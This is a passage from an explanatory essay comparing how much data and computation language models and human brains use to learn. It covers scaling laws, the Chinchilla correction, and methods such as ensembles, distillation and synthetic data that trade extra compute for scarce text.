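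The networks recognised the shape about as well as the chicks, or better. They went through the images 100 times, for a total of 8 million views. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a chick takes in 430,000 images on its first day, which makes about 3 million in a week, so the amounts were roughly comparable. An ability can therefore appear within days of birth without being innate. Another kind of network, built on the assumption that nearby parts of an image belong together, did 7.3% better than the main vision transformer, so built-in assumptions still helped a little.

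The networks had one advantage. After training, they got a simple classifier that learned from 11,000 labelled images, while the chicks got no labels. The networks did about as well as the chicks even when all the labelled images came from one range of viewpoints, so this task gives no sign that chicks have a better learning rule. But telling two shapes apart is a modest skill, and Orhan's much broader test of object recognition suggested that machines need vastly more experience than people.

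### Choosing what to learn from

A learner that chooses its own experience can learn from much less data. Suppose someone wants to find the temperature at which a material melts, to within one of 1,000 steps. If they can choose each test, they can halve the remaining range every time by testing its middle, so ten tests are enough (2^10 = 1,024). If the test temperatures are random, they will need something like 1,000 tests to find the right step.

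EMPA chooses its tests in a similar way, by planning how to touch kinds of object it hasn't touched before. A learner's knowledge helps partly by guiding these choices. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced this planning with mostly random exploration, EMPA failed about as many games as Double DQN, although it kept all its built-in knowledge about objects and physics.

A child who doesn't know what something is can point at it and ask, but most neural networks don't choose what they learn from. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* (2024) describes the networks that scientists usually compare with animals as passive consumers of data. In pre-training, a language model is trained on whatever its developer selected, including much that it could already predict.

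People also get feedback on their own mistakes. A teacher can see from one page of homework that a student keeps losing minus signs and needs practice with them. Often people don't need a teacher. Sutskever says a teenager learning to drive can tell immediately how badly it is going, because people have a robust value function, a sense of whether things are going well before the final result arrives. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model learns nothing until it has finished its answer and received a score. Sutskever thinks value functions would make this training more efficient, but that the same results are possible without them, only more slowly.

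Feedback on its own mistakes isn't enough to make a machine learn as fast as a person. AlphaStar had such feedback and a value function too, but still trained on 13,300 years of play. Choosing good experiments could matter more, at least where a learner can run them. It probably saves less data in learning a first language, because children hear most of their words in conversations that other people started. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that today's best models can already choose informative moves in an unfamiliar game, but they learned to do so from data that was mostly chosen for them.

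## Does learning from more data mean performing more operations?

Machines learn from far more data than people, but whether they also perform more operations depends on how many they perform on each piece of data. We can calculate that number for language models.

### Counting the operations in a training run

For an ordinary language model, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual approximation:

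training compute ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Running the network on a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Backpropagation costs about twice as much, because it has to work out how the error depends on every parameter and on every signal between layers. That adds 4 FLOP. The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which matters mainly when the text is very long.

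Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has 1.04 trillion parameters. Most of them are in small sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through only 8 of the 384 experts in a layer. According to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), a token uses 32.6 billion parameters, and the main stage of training used 15.5 trillion tokens. N in the formula is the number of parameters in use, so the total is

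6 × 3.26 × 10^10 × 1.55 × 10^13 ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This leaves out the reinforcement learning that came afterwards.

A network built this way can grow without performing more operations per token. In Moonshot's small-scale experiments, adding experts while using only eight per token reduced the model's error. A model with 64 experts needed 1.69 times as much compute as one with 384 to reach the same error.

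### Kimi K2 and an 18-year-old

Patel estimates that a person has taken in 2 × 10^8 words by age 18. Eighteen years is 5.7 × 10^8 seconds, so at Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, the person's brain has performed about 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

| | Kimi K2 | Person at 18 | Model divided by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or words | 1.55 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^8 | 77,500 |
| FLOP per token or word | 2 × 10^11 | 2.8 × 10^15 | 1/14,500 |
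| Total FLOP | 3 × 10^24 | 5.7 × 10^23 | 5.3 |

Kimi K2 learned from nearly 80,000 times as much text as a person but used only about five times as many operations, because the brain performs about 15,000 times as many operations per word. Converting Kimi K2's tokens to words would lower the data ratio to about 58,000 but leave its total number of operations unchanged.

The result depends heavily on how much computing a brain does, so the next table repeats the comparison for the low and high ends of Carlsmith's plausible range.

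| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | Person's total by 18 (FLOP) | Brain's FLOP per word, divided by model's per token | Model's total, divided by person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5.7 × 10^21 | 145 | 530 |
| 10^15 | 5.7 × 10^23 | 14,500 | 5.3 |
| 10^17 | 5.7 × 10^25 | 1.45 million | 0.05 |

At the high end of the estimates for the person's brain, Kimi K2 used about a nineteenth as many operations as the person. At the low end, it used 530 times as many, which is still far less than the 77,500-fold difference in data.

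The comparison also counts all of the brain's operations toward language, although much of the brain's work is seeing, moving and keeping the body going. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes guesses that at least a tenth or so of the cortex mainly stores the kind of information that a language model has. If only a tenth of the brain's operations counted, Kimi K2 would have used about 53 times as many operations as the person, based on Carlsmith's central estimate.

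Newer models use more data and more operations. DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on more than 32 trillion tokens, using 49 billion parameters on each token. That comes to at least 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 16 times the person's total, for 160,000 times as much text. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters on each token. It therefore performs about three times as many operations per token as K2.

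The ratios show that a model can learn from far more data than a person while performing only somewhat more operations, or even fewer. They don't measure how much compute it would take to match a person, because these models know far more facts than an 18-year-old and are worse at learning on the job.

### The choice of unit cancels out

Another advantage of the ratio of total operations over the ratio of data is that it doesn't depend on what counts as a piece of data. The blog post *On the efficiency of human intelligence* compares a three-year-old with Llama 65B, a language model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per token, the model received 2.24 × 10^13 bits. By age three, a child who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 47 million waking seconds. The child has therefore received more data than the model if each second contains more than about 474,000 bits, which the post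 argues vision alone easily provides.

A three-year-old has heard perhaps 24 million words, so in words the model had tens of thousands of times as much data as the child. In bits, it may have had less. But Llama 65B used

6 × 6.5 × 10^10 × 1.4 × 10^12 ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP,

and a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 9.5 × 10^22 in three years. The model used about six times as many operations as the child whether one counts the data in words, seconds or bits. Choosing a smaller unit gives the child more pieces of data and fewer operations on each one, and the two changes cancel.

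The dispute about sensory data therefore matters less for computation than for sample efficiency. People can disagree about whether a child learns from a petabyte of vision or only from words and still get the same total number of operations for the brain.

### How error depends on size and data

The formula for training compute gives the cost of a training run but not how well the model will do. For that, researchers use scaling laws. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. People call it the Chinchilla law, after the model that the team then built to test it:

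L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

- L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-seven chance would have a loss of about 1.95.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
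- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, N.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from having a limited number of training tokens, D.
- A, B, α and β are constants that researchers choose to fit the results. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the extra loss shrinks as the network or the data grows.

The original constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the results from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula.

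| Constant | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

DeepMind's fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors across models instead of adding them up. The published paper also rounded β to 0.28, which made the fit noticeably worse. The original constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter to get the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. The corrected constants imply about 20, which agrees with the team's two other methods and is the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla (70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens).

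*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) reports that researchers still commonly fit the formula this way. But developers now often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model costs less to run after training.

### Are people efficient because brains are large?

Under the Chinchilla law, a bigger network needs less data to reach the same loss. The LessWrong post uses this to explain part of people's advantage in learning from less data. A brain has roughly 15 times as many synapses as the rumoured number of parameters in Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models. An animal can learn only from what happens in its lifetime, but it can grow more synapses if it can get enough energy to run them. Evolution would therefore have favoured very large networks that learn from very little data, which the post calls a terrible use of a fixed amount of compute.

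Byrnes has suggested that spare capacity might help a learner because a large network can represent a vast number of unlikely hypotheses at once, in case evidence for one of them gradually builds up. After learning, it can discard nearly all of them. This would also explain why training a large network and then compressing it often works better than training a small one from the start.

Patel objects that a larger model can't help nearly enough, because the formula adds separate terms for parameters and data. Extra parameters can therefore remove only the loss that comes from having too few of them. One can calculate this limit for a developer who starts with the best possible split of a fixed amount of compute between parameters and data.

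1. With compute fixed, making the network 1% bigger means using about 1% less data. The size term falls by about α% and the data term rises by about β%. At the best split these changes cancel, so

   α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

2. The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together come to

   (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.

3. With unlimited parameters the size term disappears. The developer can then reduce the data to some smaller amount D′, until the data term alone equals that total:

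   B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.

4. Rearranging gives the greatest possible saving in data:

   D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

The original constants give an 8.5-fold saving and the corrected ones a 7.1-fold saving. Patel rounds this to about tenfold. He puts the human advantage at thousands to millions of times, and concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether".

With the corrected constants, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.97. The table shows how many tokens networks of other sizes would need to reach the same loss.

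| Parameters | Tokens needed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| 1 trillion | 350 billion | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| 10 trillion | 250 billion | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 100 trillion (about one per synapse) | 210 billion | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| Unlimited | 190 billion | Unlimited |

A network the size of a brain would need six to seven times less data than Chinchilla but over 200 times as much compute. It would still need about a thousand times as many tokens as the number of words a person takes in by age 18. Better sample efficiency in this case means worse compute efficiency, so needing more data can simply be the result of saving operations.

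### How far to trust the limit

Patel's limit assumes that the developer starts from the best split of compute between network size and data, which many developers deliberately avoid. For example, a network with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has so few parameters for its data that most of its avoidable loss comes from its size. By the corrected formula, a network of unlimited size would reach the same loss with about 90 billion tokens, less than 1/160 as many. Size could therefore explain more of the gap for small models trained on a lot of data. This might also apply to self-driving cars, whose computers have to run small networks, although the formula's constants were fitted to text and can't be expected to hold for driving.

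The formula also assumes that every token is new, but the brain may go back over what it has seen, and a developer can train on the same text several times. Experiments on fixed amounts of data examine this repeated training. The formula describes only one family of networks, trained in one way. Patel says different constants wouldn't change the nature of his result, but a different architecture might not follow the same formula.

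Recent work at Meta shows that the formula is wrong in one respect that could have mattered here. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that parameters and data don't affect the loss independently. Increasing both together reduces it by more than the separate effects would suggest. The original formula is accurate when the two are in balance, but is off by several percent when a network has far too much of one. Their replacement is

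L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E,

where k controls how strongly the two interact. On their main sets of training runs k came out between 0.31 and 0.45, while the Chinchilla law assumes it is 1.

But this doesn't make size an adequate explanation, so Patel's conclusion holds up well on this point. Two networks still have the same loss whenever the sum inside the brackets is the same, so the same derivation works and k drops out. With the constants that Videau and colleagues fitted to their two full sets of runs, unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 2.7 in one case and 7.7 in the other.

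It is riskier to apply any such formula to a brain, which has about 100,000 synapses for every second of life. The largest early language models, such as GPT-3, had only 0.5 to 1 parameters per token. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the Chinchilla law fitted badly for five runs with more than 2.5 parameters per token, and left them out of their main fit. Some of the larger models among these had losses up to 70% higher than others with similar compute, and nobody knows why. If anything, this suggests that very large networks trained on little data do worse than the formula predicts, though those runs may just have used poor settings.

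So brain size probably accounts for about one of the several orders of magnitude by which large models need more data than people, and perhaps two for small models. Most of the gap needs another explanation, such as people having a better learning algorithm or useful knowledge at birth.

### The argument that brains have too little data

The same formula can also support the opposite conclusion, that machines may need less compute than brains. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the brain uses more operations than necessary to reach its level of ability, because it is far too big for the amount of experience it gets.

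The calculation treats each of the brain's 10^14 synapses as a parameter and each second of a 30-year life as a data point, or about 10^9 data points in total. At 20 data points per parameter, a network of that size should learn from 2 × 10^15 data points, which would take over 60 million years at one per second. Evolution was limited by animals' lifespans, but an engineer can build a smaller network and train it on more data. Forethought estimates that this would match the brain's performance with four to five orders of magnitude less training compute. Tamay Besiroglu, who led the correction of the Chinchilla constants, calculated a reduction of 4.5 orders of magnitude.

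One can check this with the corrected constants by finding the cheapest network that would have the same loss as the brain.

| | Parameters | Data points | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network | 10^14 | 10^9 | 6 × 10^23 |
| Cheapest network with the same loss | 2.9 × 10^8 | 7 × 10^9 | 1.2 × 10^19 |

The smaller network needs seven times as much data but about 49,000 times less compute. (With the original constants, the factor is about 35,000, or 4.5 orders of magnitude.) Someone who compared only the data would call the smaller network the worse learner and might wrongly conclude that it needed more computation.

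The main estimates in Cotra's forecast gave the machine about a million lifetimes of experience. By that standard, a brain with one lifetime of experience is far from fully trained. A brain-sized network trained on a million lifetimes of data would be much better than a person, and matching a person should take far less than the 10^31 FLOP she estimated.

### Why the saving may not exist

The number in the table can't be right for present methods. A training run of 10^19 FLOP used about as much compute as training Carlsmith's example of an image classifier, and about 50,000 times less than training Chinchilla. Researchers have trained many language models with this much compute, and none can do what a person does. Constants fitted to language models therefore can't describe how a brain learns. Forethought warns that the best balance of size and data might be completely different for a brain,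 but still thinks it very plausible that brains have too little data.

This creates a problem for anyone who accepts both Patel's argument and Forethought's. Patel uses the formula to show that people must be on a different curve, but Forethought's saving depends on the brain being on the same curve or a similar one. If people have a learning algorithm that gets much more out of each experience, their brains are less short of data than they seem.

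To see how much this matters, suppose that a text model needs more than one piece of data to learn as much as the brain learns from one piece of experience, and that the rest of the corrected formula stays the same.

| Value of one piece of experience, in text-model pieces | Compute saved by using a smaller network and more data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49,000 times |
| 1,000 | 50 times |
| 100,000 | 1.8 times |

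If the brain's algorithm is 100,000 times better at using data, the brain is already about the right size for a 30-year life, and there is almost no compute to save. Forethought's argument is strongest if people need little data mainly because their brains are large, and not because they are much better learners than machines. That is unlikely, because there is a limit to how much a larger brain can make up for having less data.

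The ratio of 20 is uncertain too. Besiroglu and colleagues mention work by DeepSeek in which the best ratio was lower for better data, so good teaching might reduce how much experience a brain should ideally have. The best ratio may also change with scale. Videau and colleagues found that it fell as compute increased in one set of training runs, but their formula implied that it should rise in another. When extrapolated to the largest training runs, their formula and the Chinchilla law gave best ratios that differed by a factor of 100.

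### Byrnes's doubts

Byrnes reached the same argument from a different puzzle. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much compute as the engineer's brain uses in a year of work. For AI, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, put that ratio at several hundred million. If the brain is far too large for the amount of experience it gets, that would explain why training it seems to take so little compute compared with running it.

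Byrnes thinks this is probably part of the explanation but doubts that it is most of it. He thinks the part of the brain that learns works too differently from a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, for the Chinchilla law to apply even approximately. He also thinks the explanation is hard to reconcile with the way people's skills level off, since one might expect people who were millions of years short of practice to keep improving all their lives. He admits that this evidence is not clear-cut, because ageing affects performance too.

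His other reason is that the brain may store much less than its number of synapses suggests. He first estimated that an adult brain holds at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. A reader then reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, and he raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes. The brain may have so many synapses because they do its calculations as well as store its memories. If a fact is used in a thousand different calculations, the brain might need a thousand synapses to hold it, while a computer could store it once and look it up each time.

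This would shrink the mismatch but not remove it. At 16 bits per parameter, 100 gigabytes would hold about 50 billion parameters. With 20 data points per parameter and one data point per second, the ideal training time would still be more than 30,000 years. The objection about the learning algorithm is more serious because it would make the calculation meaningless rather than just inaccurate.

In a comment on the LessWrong post, Byrnes raises a similar objection to the idea that brains are just very large language models. He accepts that the idea is coherent and could explain both why people need less data and why machines have not caught up. He rejects it because brains keep learning throughout life, appear to plan with a learned model of the world, and have cortical circuits that look nothing like transformer layers.

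### Very little data and unlimited computation

The clearest case of a learner that saves data by using more operations is a theoretical one called Solomonoff induction. It considers every possible computer program that could have produced the data so far. It gives each program a weight of

2^(−length in bits),

so a program that is one bit longer counts for half as much. It then discards the programs that don't match the data and predicts whatever the rest predict, weighted in this way. After seeing 2, 4, 8, 16, it would put most of its weight on short programs such as "keep doubling".

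A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that this method needs very little data unless what it is learning is very complicated. If a 100-bit program produced the data, a few hundred well-chosen yes-or-no observations would normally be enough to rule out most of the other programs. But there are about 2.5 × 10^30 programs of up to 100 bits. A computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need 80,000 years to test them all, and some would never finish running, so no computer can carry out the method exactly. The commenter adds that practical approximations also seem to need a lot of computation.

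A learner at the opposite extreme would do almost nothing with each observation and rely on having many. For example, a program that predicts the next word by counting which words have followed the current one needs only a few operations per word, but it would need an immense amount of text to predict even moderately well. Between these extremes, a change in method can save both data and operations. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with Muon, a newer method of adjusting parameters. In Moonshot's experiments, Muon gave clearly better results than the standard method with the same data, network size and compute.

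## Can extra computation make up for scarce data?

Solomonoff induction suggests that a learner with enough computing power could manage with very little data. Practical training methods can also make up for some missing data by doing more computation on each piece of text. Companies have had little reason to try this, because they could usually get more text.

### Why companies used more text instead

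Training on a repeated token takes as many operations as training on a new one, and it teaches the model no more and often less. A company that still has unused text of the same quality should therefore use that first. Companies have mostly tried to save computation. For example, in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic reports matching the base version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro with about a fiftieth of the FLOP.

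Text is becoming the scarcer resource. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by 3% while pre-training compute grows fourfold. Five years at those rates would bring about 1,000 times as much compute but only 16% more text. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that in 2026 training sets would be as large as the whole stock of public human-written text.

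### Repeated passes and overfitting

The simplest way to get more out of a text is to train on it several times. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research which found that four passes over a text are almost as good as four times as much new text, but that the returns diminish rapidly after about 40 passes. Training for four passes therefore gives almost the same result with a quarter of the text and no extra computation, since the model processes the same number of tokens either way.

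Kim and colleagues at Stanford University asked how much a language model could improve with only 200 million tokens of web text but no limit on computation. They first tried the standard approach of making more passes over the text and using larger networks. Both eventually made the models worse at predicting new text, and a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

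A network with more parameters than training tokens has room to memorise its training text, so it can overfit. By the tenth pass over a report of a football match, it may predict the goalscorer's name because it has memorised the report. That reduces its error on the training text but doesn't help with other matches, and the memorised detail can interfere with more general patterns.

The standard remedy is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update. A pattern that occurs in thousands of documents keeps rebuilding the parameters it depends on, while a detail from one document tends to fade. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that 3.2, more than 30 times as much, was best for their two largest networks. With the right setting for each size, bigger networks were always better, and the loss followed

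L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Even an unlimited network would therefore have a loss of 3.43.

### Averaging many models

Kim and colleagues got below that limit with an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same text whose predictions are combined. The models differ only in their random starting parameters and the order of the training text. If either the star rating or the wording can identify a hostile review, one model may rely on the rating and another on the wording, so together they can correctly classify reviews that either alone would misclassify. Averaging their predictions also cancels some of their random errors. Three models of 300 million parameters each did better than the formula predicts for a single model of any size.

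Larger ensembles worked best when each model made twice as many passes over the data with half the weight decay. Each model then overfitted more, but the models made more varied mistakes.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Data saving over standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, best result | 3.75 | – |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited network | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 | – |
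| Unlimited number of unlimited models | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The last three rows are extrapolations, and the final one comes from fitting a curve to the limits of other curves. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters and saved a factor of 3.75. Assuming 16 passes per model, as their rule for ensembles implies, it took

6 × (1.4 × 10^9 parameters) × (2 × 10^8 tokens) × 16 passes × 5 models ≈ 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP.

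The standard method would have needed 750 million tokens to do as well, so the ensemble saved 550 million tokens, using about 2.4 × 10^11 FLOP for each token saved. Training a single network of the same size on a new token takes only 8.4 × 10^9 FLOP, about 30 times less.

The savings were similar when Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens. They fitted each method's results with

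L = A/D^α + E,

and found nearly the same α and E for all three methods. If those really are equal, two methods reach the same loss when A₁/D₁^α = A₂/D₂^α, so the ratio of the data they need is always (A₁/A₂)^(1/α), however much data there is. That is encouraging, but Kimi K2's training set was nearly 10,000 times larger than the largest one in this experiment.

Kim and colleagues report an even larger data saving, 17.5-fold, for a model that had already completed ordinary training. An ensemble of eight copies of Llama 3.2 3B, trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one copy trained on all 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. Some of the saving probably comes from better settings, because the copy trained on 73 billion tokens used another team's settings, and using fewer examples per update raised a single model's score on the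 smaller dataset from 30.6% to 34.5%.

### Fitting the ensemble into a small model

An ensemble also takes more compute to run, because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues avoided this with distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. They generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained a single new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original data. The ensemble's loss was 3.32 and the new model's was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size without distillation. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement with an eighth as many parameters.

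A method that learns slowly and uses a lot of compute in training can still produce a compact system, which counts against the view that worse learning must lead to systems that need more compute to run. Even distilling a single 300-million-parameter model into a new model of the same size produced a better model than the original. The new model reached a loss of about 3.43, the limit for single models trained with strong weight decay.

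### NanoGPT Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open competition on the same problem. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on new text wins. The unlimited track allows up to 64 Nvidia H100 chips for a week. The organisers initially estimated their starting entry's data efficiency at 2.4-fold. By 19 March, Q Labs had reached tenfold with an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models totalling 18 billion parameters. These models also ran some of their layers several times on each token, which adds computation but not parameters.

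*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) provides the reference curve that converts losses into data savings. The curve shows the best loss that ordinary small models of three sizes reached with 100 million to 2 billion tokens. The table applies this curve to Q Labs' records, so its first figure differs from the original 2.4.

| Date (2026) | Loss | Data saving | Hours on an eight-chip server |
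|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | 3.402 | 3.9 times | 0.8 |
| 27 February | 3.264 | 5.2 times | 6.7 |
| 19 March | 3.045 | 10 times | 88 |
| 23 April | 3.001 | 12.1 times | 272 |
| June | 2.987 | 12.9 times | – |

The June result comes from Mandal and colleagues, who took Solomonoff induction as their inspiration. They wanted many different explanations of the same text without training a new model from scratch for each one:

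1. They repeatedly raised and lowered the size of the updates during training. Large updates push the network towards a new solution, and small ones let it settle there.
2. They saved a copy of the network each time it settled, after every two passes.
3. After the first few copies, each new one learned from the text and from the predictions of the copy before it.
4. They used a small set of unseen text to decide how much weight each copy's predictions should get. The best group included copies that were mediocre on their own but right where the others were wrong.

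The June run did this from five random starting points, made 960 passes in total and produced 480 copies. On three tests of science and everyday reasoning, its average accuracy corresponded to a 16-fold data saving.

These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Kim and colleagues, whose standard method already included repeated passes over the data, whereas the Slowrun reference appears to make only one. Mandal and colleagues found that four ordinary passes over the 100 million tokens gave a loss of 3.365, almost exactly what the reference models got from 400 million tokens (3.367). Repeated passes alone therefore gave a fourfold saving in data, and the more compute-intensive methods contributed roughly another threefold. Measured from one pass, the 3.75-fold saving of Kim and colleagues might similarly be about 15-fold.

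Q Labs calls it an open question whether the winning methods will work with more data. Settings that suit a short training run can be bad for a long one. Baron and colleagues, some of them also at Q Labs, found that an earlier method got worse once it used more than about 10^19 FLOP on 100 million tokens, because its weight decay stayed fixed while the networks grew and made more passes over the data. By adjusting the settings and adding ensembles, they reduced the loss from 3.35 to 3.27 at 10^19 FLOP and to just under 3.20 at 10^20.

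Their formula also shows why ensembles have not been worthwhile for large companies. Training a second model becomes the best use of extra compute only above about

1.4 × 10^4 × U^1.9 FLOP,

where U is the number of different tokens available. For 100 million tokens this is about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. For Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion it would be 1.6 × 10^29, some 50,000 times the compute of K2's main training stage. That extrapolates far beyond the 400 million tokens Baron and colleagues tested, so the exact figure means little. But with ten times as much text, the threshold rises about 80-fold, and a company with trillions of tokens would normally do better to train one larger model.

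### Writing new text from old

Yang and colleagues, at Apple and Stanford, used computation to write more training text. Their method, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, looks for connections between documents that ordinary training misses:

1. It finds pairs of documents on related subjects, such as a scientific paper and a program based on it.
2. It trains a model to write the second document of a pair when given the first.
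3. It gives this model documents from the original collection, and then trains a new model on the originals and the results together.

For example, given a forum post reviewing coffee houses in San Diego, the model wrote an essay about espresso machines and coffee beans. No stronger model supplies outside knowledge. However, about 15% of the generated documents in the smaller experiment and 9% in the larger one contained factual errors, compared with 2% of real documents.

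Yang and colleagues compared 3-billion-parameter models that all processed the same number of tokens. The baseline trained on its text 20 times, while the "oracle" had far more real text to train on.

| | Smaller experiment | Larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Real text available | 10 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens |
| Generated text | 75 billion tokens | 125 billion tokens |
| Tokens processed in training | 200 billion | 1 trillion |
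| Gain in accuracy from generated text | 2.32 points | 0.84 points |
| Gain in accuracy from more real text | 5.54 points | 1.73 points |
| Share of the oracle's gain | 42% | 48% |

The method therefore achieved the same share of the available gain with five times as much text, although the gain itself was smaller. Yang and colleagues say the oracle had 20 times as much real text as the baseline, which is true only of the smaller experiment. In the larger one, they ran out of distinct documents, so the oracle had 482 billion tokens, less than ten times as many as the baseline.

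They don't convert these gains into a data saving, but a rough estimate is possible. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of text, 42% of the gain from 20 times as much text is equivalent to having 20^0.42, or about 3.5, times as much. That is probably too high, because four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text, so the oracle could have done nearly as well with only five times as much. On that assumption, the saving is 5^0.42, or about twofold.

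The token count for the final training run also omits much of the computation. The model that generates the text must first be trained, and generating 75 billion tokens takes another 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP. If that model's initial training was as long as the final run, the whole procedure took about twice as many operations as the baseline.

### Practising on patterns before text

Some methods seem to save both data and computation. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) briefly trained language models on data that contained no language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to the cells around it. The grids measured 12 by 12 cells, each cell had ten possible states, and a small random neural network supplied a new rule for every sequence. The model had to predict how each grid would develop. It couldn't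 rely on a memorised rule, so it had to work out the current one from earlier grids, which might be good practice for in-context learning.

After 164 million tokens of this, the models trained on ordinary text. In most of the experiments, their perplexity was up to about 6% lower than without the automata. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a 6% reduction lowers the loss by about 0.06.) Training first on automata also worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of text. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, reached the final loss of an ordinary model 1.6 times as quickly, including the time spent on automata. It would need about 61 billion tokens instead of 98 billion, and about 7 × 10^20 fewer FLOP. A model about half that size, trained on less text, was only 1.3 times as quick.

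In October, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on this result in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They repeated one of the experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and found a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. They then changed the size of the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training. This improved the model trained without automata by 9.0% and eliminated the advantage of training on automata first.

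They also tested automata, nested brackets and other artificial data with a fixed amount of computation. Training on ordinary text was always at least as good for predicting text, even when it meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. Adding artificial data on top of normal training helped models that had only about as much text as a child encounters, 50 million or 100 million tokens, but the benefit was gone at 1 billion tokens. One likely reason is that models started to forget the artificial patterns as soon as they moved on to text.

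Stern and colleagues did not test a 3-billion-parameter model, so the largest gain that Lee and colleagues reported might still be real. But the better starting numbers improved the model without any extra data or operations, as Muon did for Kimi K2, so they are now a clearer example of such a gain than the automata are.

### What a saved token costs

One can compare the methods by dividing all the training operations by the number of tokens saved, as in the calculation for the five-model ensemble. For the June Slowrun result, the basic formula gives 1.1 × 10^10 FLOP per token. The repeated layers and the predictions from earlier copies raise this to about 3 × 10^10, so 960 passes over 100 million tokens took roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The table's token savings for Baron and colleagues come from applying the Slowrun reference curve to their losses.

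| Method | Data saving | FLOP per token saved | Most text tested (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes | almost 4 times | no extra | – |
| Kim and colleagues, one model | 2.1 times | 6 × 10^10 | 1.6 billion |
| Kim and colleagues, five models | 3.75 times | 2 × 10^11 | 1.6 billion |
| Baron and colleagues | 6 times | 2 × 10^11 | 400 million |
| Mandal and colleagues, 256 passes | 12 times | 7 × 10^11 | 100 million |
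| Mandal and colleagues, 960 passes | 12.9 times | 2 × 10^12 | 100 million |
| Yang and colleagues | 2 to 3.5 times | 3 to 8 × 10^11 | 50 billion |
| Lee and colleagues | 1.6 times (disputed) | saves FLOP | 98 billion |

Training models of these sizes on a new token takes only about 1 to 2 × 10^10 FLOP. Saving a token by any of the methods that use extra computation takes several times to a few hundred times as much, so when more text is available, using it requires less computation.

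The computation needed to save each token also rises steeply. Going from 256 to 960 passes took nearly four times as many operations but raised the data saving only from 12-fold to 12.9-fold. Each additional token saved required about 2 × 10^13 FLOP, roughly 30 times the average for the first 256 passes.

### How much of the gap this closes

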